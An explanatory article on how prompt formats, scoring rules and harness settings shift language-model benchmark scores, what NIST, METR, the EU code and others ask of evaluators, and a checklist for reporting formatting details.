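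Hugging Face concluded that evaluation results depend on small details of prompts and tokens, but the large gaps in its results probably come from the scoring rule. The original code and HELM used different labels and spacing and handled stray next tokens differently, yet their scores for all eight models agree to within 2.5 points. Large gaps appear only with lm-eval, which scored the full text of the options. The two weakest models in the table scored higher under that rule, just as GPT-NeoX did better without answer letters in Biderman and colleagues' test on ARC-Challenge. However, lm-eval's prompt also differed from the others, so its missing subject line may also have had some effect.

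Tokenization may also have contributed. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a post on the leaderboard's discussion page, a user reported that the leaderboard was running an old version of lm-eval with a tokenization bug, and that a later version would raise the LLaMA models' scores by about 5 points on average.

Hugging Face considered choosing the program with the highest average score, reasoning that it would bring out the most ability. It thought this would favor the original code, although HELM's average over the eight models is slightly higher, at 42.6% against 42.3%. Either choice would have put GPT-NeoX and Falcon-7B close to the 25% expected from guessing, even though their lm-eval scores suggested that they knew more. No single program was right for measuring the best that each of the eight models could do. The maintainers of lm-eval later changed its MMLU test to match the original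 code, and Hugging Face began to rerun the leaderboard.

### How harnesses handle formatting now

Harness developers have since made formatting easier to see and control. But settings can interact, as the chat template and target delimiter do in lm-eval. To reproduce a score, a reader therefore needs the name and version of the harness and every setting the tester changed.

Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a leaderboard on which every model gets simple, standardized prompts and anyone can read the raw prompts and predictions. The leaderboard was a response to MMLU scores that readers could not compare because developers had run the test in different ways. Hugging Face has archived its own leaderboard after evaluating more than 11,000 models, but still maintains an evaluation suite called lighteval.

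Different programs still run the same test differently. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares how several of them present GPQA Diamond. One, openbench, tells the model to end with a line such as "Answer: C", adds a system message (a standing instruction placed before the user's turn) and samples at a temperature of 0.5. Another has no system message and a default temperature of 1.0, and the higher temperature makes the answers more random.

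Prompt formatting seems to have modest effects on strong models' scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond agree with independent runs. It also tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, with high reasoning effort, under different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. With 198 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3 points for a single run, so the test can't exclude an effect of several points. But a collapse like those of the small models in earlier experiments looks unlikely under any of these settings.

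### What official guidance asks for

The main US guidance is a draft called *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST announced it in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. The guidance is voluntary and aimed mainly at the technical staff who run evaluations.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the NIST draft discusses prompt sensitivity and sensitivity analyses, in which a tester changes a setting and measures the effect. The draft warns that the statistical analysis may not account for prompt format, even though changing the format can shift results randomly or systematically. It also recommends that evaluators qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual questions.

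The Princeton researchers thought the draft understated the problem. In more than 500 benchmark runs, they had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The agents often coped with real technical faults, such as an unresponsive server, but could fail when someone reworded a request. The researchers asked NIST to recommend reporting how performance changes across equivalent prompts. Their evidence concerns wording more than layout, but a tester could report the effects of both in the same way.

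A companion publication from NIST applies statistical models to the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and divides the variation in those results among its sources. A tester could add format as another source. NIST's most recent draft, announced in November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers uplift, or how much an AI system increases what people can do. When study participants write their own prompts, the variety of formats is part of what the study measures, so there is less reason to control it.

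The guide from the International Network builds on NIST's January draft and gives more detail on elicitation. The changes it lists for evaluators to try include adjusting the format to suit the model. Evaluators should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, including for settings they later discarded. A reader could work out the spread from such a record, although the guide has no instruction to report the spread itself.

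The Network also recommends dividing the benchmark into three separate parts:

| Part | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory set | 2 to 5 questions | Trying things by hand and reading the outputs |
| Tuning set | 70% to 80% | Choosing the prompt and settings |
| Evaluation set | 20% to 30% | The final score only |

The separation prevents the selection bias described above, and the Network calls failing to separate the data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The suggested sizes work poorly for a small benchmark. On AQuA, reserving 20% to 30% for the final score leaves only 51 to 76 questions, which gives that score a standard error of 6 to 7 points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions in a set usually matters more than the set's share of the total. A tester comparing a few ordinary formats could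 reasonably reserve half or more of the questions for the final score.

The Network also warns that a misconfigured chat template can degrade a model without any visible sign in the total score, and suggests using the exploratory set to check that results roughly match published ones. This check needs a larger sample. Five questions can expose a model that never answers, but they can't distinguish 52% from 69%, the gap for Llama-3.1-8B with Su and colleagues' unusual prompts. A hundred questions would usually be enough.

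The UK institute's protocol is a checklist for its own researchers, with similar steps. They set a baseline, run a pilot study, look for egregious failures and fix them, and report the techniques that didn't help along with those that did. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, takes the same approach. In AXRP's interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), METR's founder describes a protocol in which the tester removes all spurious failures on a set of development tasks before running the test tasks, then watches for signs of trouble. A spurious failure is one that doesn't reflect a lack of ability, such as an answer in the wrong format. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also mentions research on how the scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent, affects how long a task the model can complete. For agents, the scaffold includes much of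 the formatting.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has the strictest requirements. It is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign the code commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that minimizes the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities. Their elicitation must at least match the abilities of people who might misuse the model, and it must reflect the conditions in which they expect others to use it. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation.

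The code lists prompt engineering among the elicitation techniques but doesn't mention separators or labels. Formatting still falls within its general standard, since its examples of good practice include rerunning an evaluation under different conditions while varying individual parts. The code also calls for enough engineering support to find software bugs that would make a model look less capable than it is, which covers faulty stop sequences and extraction rules.

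Signatories report to the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model and scored the answers, along with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five examples are enough to show the prompt format but too few to check the parse rate. If 10% of a model's answers can't be parsed, a random sample of five has a 59% chance of including none of them, so the AI Office would need to use its right to ask for more.

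### What developers disclose

Most of this information goes to a regulator. Under the European code, developers publish only summaries of their reports, and only when necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The public usually depends on the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its safety tests.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' disclosures with the European requirement, for models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It checks for forms of elicitation such as the computing power spent on each answer, rate limits, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. One entry credits a developer with using flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and reporting results that allow five attempts at a task.

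Both disclosures help readers judge format effects, because a generous token limit makes truncated answers less likely and repeated attempts can make up for a badly formatted one. But a developer could satisfy every item on that list with a single prompt layout. A reader can't tell from "We used prompt engineering" how many layouts the developer compared, or whether the reported score comes from the questions used to choose between them.

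When a system card claims that a model is below a risk threshold, a reader can look for the prompt, the number of formats tried, the share of answers the scoring program could not read, and the distance between the highest score and the threshold. If the threshold is 60%, uncertainty about the format weakens the claim much more for a model that scores 54% than for one that scores 20%.

### A reporting checklist

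Each item in the following list allows a reader to rule out a particular explanation for the score.

| What to report | What a reader can then rule out |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt, with spaces and line breaks made visible | A missing or doubled space, or a hidden difference from another tester's prompt |
| The chat template and any system message | A template that doesn't match the model |
| The scoring rule, with the extraction code | A gap that comes from scoring letters instead of full answers, or from an extractor that accepts only one style |
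| The output limit, and how many responses reached it | A low score due to truncated answers |
| The parse rate for each format | A low score due to unreadable answers |
| All the formats tried, including discarded ones, and the questions used to choose among them | A lucky or hand-picked format |
| The spread and standard deviation across formats | A ranking or threshold result that another ordinary format would reverse |

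The entry for a multiple-choice test might look like this, with invented numbers. The mark ␣ stands for a space and ⏎ for a line break.

```
Harness:       name, version, code commit, all changed settings
Prompt:        Question:␣{question}⏎A.␣{A}⏎B.␣{B}⏎C.␣{C}⏎D.␣{D}⏎Answer:
Exemplars:     5, each in its own pair of turns
Template:      developer's chat template, no system message
Scoring:       written answer, temperature 0, code attached
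Output limit:  1,024 tokens, reached by 0.4% of responses
Parse rate:    99.1% on average, 97.8% in the worst format
Formats:       20 sampled from a published list, none discarded
Search set:    1,000 questions, the same for every format
Scores:        mean 61.3%, SD 1.9, lowest 57.5%, highest 65.0%
Best format:   63.2% on 500 fresh questions (95% interval 59.0 to 67.4)
```

The first five items in the checklist take almost no extra work, because the harness already has the information. The last two require extra model calls. A tester who can't run those calls should still write "one format tried", so the reader knows that the error bar leaves out the effect of the format.

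When the benchmark is public, reporting the result and raw output for each question is also valuable, because other researchers can then run paired tests and rescore the answers.

A developer can complete nearly the whole checklist for a dangerous-capability test without revealing any of its questions. Developers have good reasons to keep the questions secret, since publishing them could help people with bad intentions or let later models train on the answers. Those reasons rarely apply to the format, because a template with the question left blank contains no hazardous information, and neither does a parse rate.
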